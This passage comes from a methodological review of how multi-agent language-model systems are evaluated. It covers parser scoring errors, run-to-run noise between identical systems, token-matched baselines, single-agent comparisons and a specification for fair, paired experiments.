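Albayaydh and Zhao then read the three free-text negotiations that the parser had recorded as failures for Llama-3.1-8B. Two were real agreements. In one, the agents had settled on a division but never wrote the word "ACCEPT", which the parser required. In the other, an agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the division instead of on its own line. The third negotiation showed real confusion, because an agent had accepted its own new offer.

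Correcting the two mistakes raises free text from 27 to 29 agreements in 30, or about 97 percent. In an earlier run with a worse parser, the figure was only 70 percent. JSON's apparent advantage for this model therefore shrank from 30 points to 10 and then to about 3. The first two figures come from separate runs, so chance may account for some of the change between them.

The missed agreements also distorted average efficiency, because a failed negotiation scores zero. Over all 30 negotiations, free text averaged 67.8 percent and plain JSON 75.8 percent. If the two missed agreements were as efficient as the others, free text would average about 72.8 percent, and the gap would fall from eight percentage points to three.

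JSON may still have helped Llama-4-Scout find better deals. Its agreements were 7.4 points more efficient with plain JSON than with free text. Counting its two recorded failures as perfect agreements would close less than a quarter of that gap. The audit covered only the other model's recorded failures. A keyword parser can also record an agreement that never happened, so an audit should include some recorded successes.

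Another parser misread bids in the same study's auction experiment. It took the first number in each reply, so when an agent numbered the steps of its reasoning, the parser could mistake a step number for the bid. This made Llama-4-Scout look less truthful than it was. After correcting the parser and repeating the experiment, Albayaydh and Zhao found that the winning agent bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 auctions.

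### Differences between identical systems

Even with perfect scoring, two runs of the same system usually give different results. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured this variation on τ²-bench's retail customer-service tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents attempted each task twice. One version of the system stored the actions from failed first attempts and warned any agent that repeated one, while another version shared nothing.

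During the first attempt there is nothing in the store, so no agent can receive a warning. The two versions give the model the same instructions, tools and settings, and any difference between their scores is noise. The paired calculation takes three steps:

1. Run both versions on the same tasks.
2. Count a win for each task that only the first version completes, a loss for each that only the second completes, and a tie for the rest.
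3. Subtract the losses from the wins and divide by the number of tasks.

In one run of 100 tasks, the version without warnings had 21 wins, 11 losses and 68 ties, which gives

(21 − 11) / 100 = 10 percentage points.

A second run gave 13 wins, 13 losses and 74 ties, a gap of zero. The two runs combined give a gap of (34 − 24)/200, or 5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12. A researcher who stopped after the first run might have reported that warnings lowered success by 10 points, although no agent had received a warning.

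A sign test can guard against this mistake. If two systems are equally good, each task that isn't a tie is equally likely to be a win or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 then occurs about 11 percent of the time, which is too often to count as evidence of a difference.

A statistically significant difference may also fail to replicate. In one run, a third version, which showed agents a summary of earlier failures, scored 18 points higher on first attempts than the version with warnings, even though there were no failures to summarise yet. The difference was significant after correcting for three comparisons. In the second run, the third version scored 3 points lower.

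These differences arose with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The simulated customer is also a language model, and a different opening message from it can change the whole conversation. *CypherMAS* used three runs per condition, which is too few to measure this variation well.

The number of tasks a study needs depends on how often the two systems disagree. If d is the share of tasks that are not ties and Δ is the true difference, a paired study needs about

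n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. With d = 0.32, as in the first run above, detecting a gain of 20 points takes 61 tasks, 10 points takes 249 and 5 points takes 1,003. If each system worked on different tasks, detecting 10 points would take 388 per system. The benchmark has only 114 retail tasks.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ten published gains from communication with their own measurements. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of the confidence interval, and one was between 12 and 15. They offer this only as a reason to measure noise, because the published studies used other models, tasks and scores. A real gain can also be smaller than 12 points, because the true difference between two identical systems is zero and the interval around it narrows as a study adds tasks. Noise also varies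 with the task and model. On first attempts, the gaps were about zero on 30 airline tasks with Haiku but reached 20 points on 30 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Second attempts, when agents could use information about earlier failures, succeeded 54 percent of the time under all three versions in the first run. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also recommend comparing results on only the tasks where the shared store contains something, because other tasks cannot show whether sharing helps. On the 35 tasks that had failed under both versions, agents recovered less often with warnings (20 percent) than without sharing (34 percent). The outcomes differed on only 17 of these tasks, so this difference could also easily be due to chance.

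### Extra samples and extra thinking

Even a real, repeatable gain may come from the team's extra computation rather than from communication. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes recording six resources for both sides of a comparison: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or checking programs.

*PACE* also sets out what each comparison can establish. To show that communication helped, a team has to beat a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question. If a baseline used no more than the team and did just as well, that is enough to rule out a gain. For example, a debate that uses 14,000 tokens and loses to a vote that uses 2,000 shows no benefit from talking. If the debate wins, the extra 12,000 tokens might be the reason.

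The cost of reading other agents' messages makes an equal-token vote larger than many researchers assume. Suppose one sample has a 200-token prompt and a 200-token answer. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, which cost 6,000 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads four answers from its peers, adding 2 × 5 × 4 × 200 = 8,000 tokens. The total of 14,000 would pay for 35 independent samples. In general, for K agents and T rounds,

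k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where k is the number of samples with the same token cost and r is the answer's share of one sample's tokens. A vote among only five samples would give debate seven times the tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies. Five of them compared teams with a single answer and with several independent samples. The teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did no better than the independent samples. Only 15 of these 53 apparent wins over the single answer were clearly larger than chance. The nine studies are not representative, since six of them were designed to question the value of agent teams.

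In a new experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, five agents debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7 percent using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1 percent using 13,982. The difference was not significant, but the results rule out an advantage of more than 3.5 points for debate. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer at the end of debate on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent samples.

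*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, limits only thinking tokens. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table gives average accuracy in percent on two sets of multi-step questions. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, each agent does one step and passes on its result, and another agent writes the answer.

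| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent did worse only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. With 5,000 or more, debate nearly caught up with it.

Systems given the same token limit can use different amounts of it. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 217 to 286 thinking tokens as a single agent and 483 to 565 as a sequential team, depending on which of the two systems got the question right. On the harder question set, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the team on 72. By the paired calculation, the single agent led by (124 − 72)/1,175, or 4.4 points, while using fewer thinking tokens. With 1,175 questions, even a gap this small is very unlikely to be chance,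 although it is well below Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's 12 points.

### When one agent is not a fair baseline

The argument that hand-overs between agents can only lose information assumes that one agent could hold the whole context, so it doesn't apply when access rules prevent that.

An agent with the whole context may also use it badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context at random positions. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, a single Qwen3-30B agent did better than the sequential team, but at 70 percent the team did better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce this reversal. They excluded tasks that require tools.

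For web research, *InfoSeeker* (2026) compares a team with single agents that had the same tools. GPT-5.1 working alone completed 6.0 percent of tasks. A team with GPT-5.1 in the managing roles and the smaller GPT-5-mini doing the searches completed 12.5 percent. *InfoSeeker* attributes the gain to dividing the evidence among separate contexts. But agents with the same tools can still run different numbers of searches and use different numbers of tokens, so extra searching by the team could explain part of the gain.

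*TeamBench* (2026) uses software to enforce a division of labour. The planner can read the full specification but not the workspace, while the executor can change the workspace but receives only a brief. Single agents still fell short of the full team when told to plan first or when they worked in two passes. This suggests that better planning does not explain the team's advantage, but giving a single agent a second pass is not the same as giving it a budget equal to the team's.

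Some measures don't apply to a single agent. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) marks its information-sharing scores as not applicable to a single agent, which has no teammate to leak data to. Recording zero leaks would give the agent credit for avoiding a mistake it could not make.

Voting can be a poor baseline too when agents hold different facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five Llama-3.1-8B agents a hidden-profile task with four options:

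| Condition | Correct, % | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five agents with partial facts | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote with 30 calls on partial facts | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other tasks | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5 | 777 |

Debate beat the 30-call vote by 17 points with almost the same compute, but it still scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing and below agents that read messages about other tasks. The misleading shared facts had made voting worse than chance, so almost anything that disrupted the agents' agreement would have raised the score. The agents shared all their private facts in only 6 percent of tasks. On this kind of task, beating a vote does not show that agents combined what they knew.

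### A specification for a sound comparison

To test whether free chat gives better answers than a fixed message form, a designer needs a main comparison that changes only the message form and keeps the model version, tasks, tools and final decision rule the same. The other conditions help explain any difference.

| Condition | What comparing it with free chat measures |
|---|---|
| Fixed message form | Effect of the form |
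| Messages from other tasks, of equal length | Effect of relevant content |
| Each agent revises alone | Effect of reading messages instead of just trying again |
| Vote on first answers | Gain over answers the team already had |
| Independent samples with equal tokens | Gain over spending the budget on more attempts |
| One agent with all the facts, where possible | Loss from dividing the facts |

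If access rules rule out the last condition for the real system, it can still serve as an upper reference in a simulation. In that case, each agent in the equal-token vote should see only its own share, and the evaluation should check that the vote scores above chance. Any program that verifies answers should be available in every condition.

Comparisons should be paired, with every condition run on the same tasks. If the protocol begins with independent answers, all conditions should start from the same saved set. The designer should put equal effort into tuning the instructions for each form of communication, using separate practice tasks.

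With the disagreement rate above, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 250 tasks. Running each task five times in each condition would also measure consistency, and comparing free-chat runs with one another would show the size of the noise. Runs of the same task are not independent, so the analysis should average them before comparing tasks. Debate used roughly 20,000 tokens per question in *PACE*. At that rate, free chat alone would need about 25 million tokens.

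The designer should set equal budget limits in advance and record actual use of all six resources, including messages that agents reread. The report should give the share of replies that reached the limit in each condition. Rodrigues's rule was not to test a difference when more than 10 percent of the agents' replies reached the limit.

After the team finishes, a separate step should put every final answer into the same format without changing its content, so that one parser can read them all. People who don't know which condition a run came from should check a sample of recorded successes and failures from each condition. If a model judges the messages, it should label asserted and attributed errors separately, and its labels should be checked against human ones. The researchers should save every output so that others can rescore it.

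To cover reliability as well as accuracy, the results should report how consistent the outcomes are across the five runs, how often the agents all agree on a wrong answer, and what share of wrong answers a supervisor would catch by reviewing split votes. They should also give separate counts of runs that return no answer and of broken rules.

The designer should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the threshold is 5 points, a finding of "no difference" requires a confidence interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5. An interval from −2 to 12, like the one for the two identical customer-service systems, would be inconclusive.
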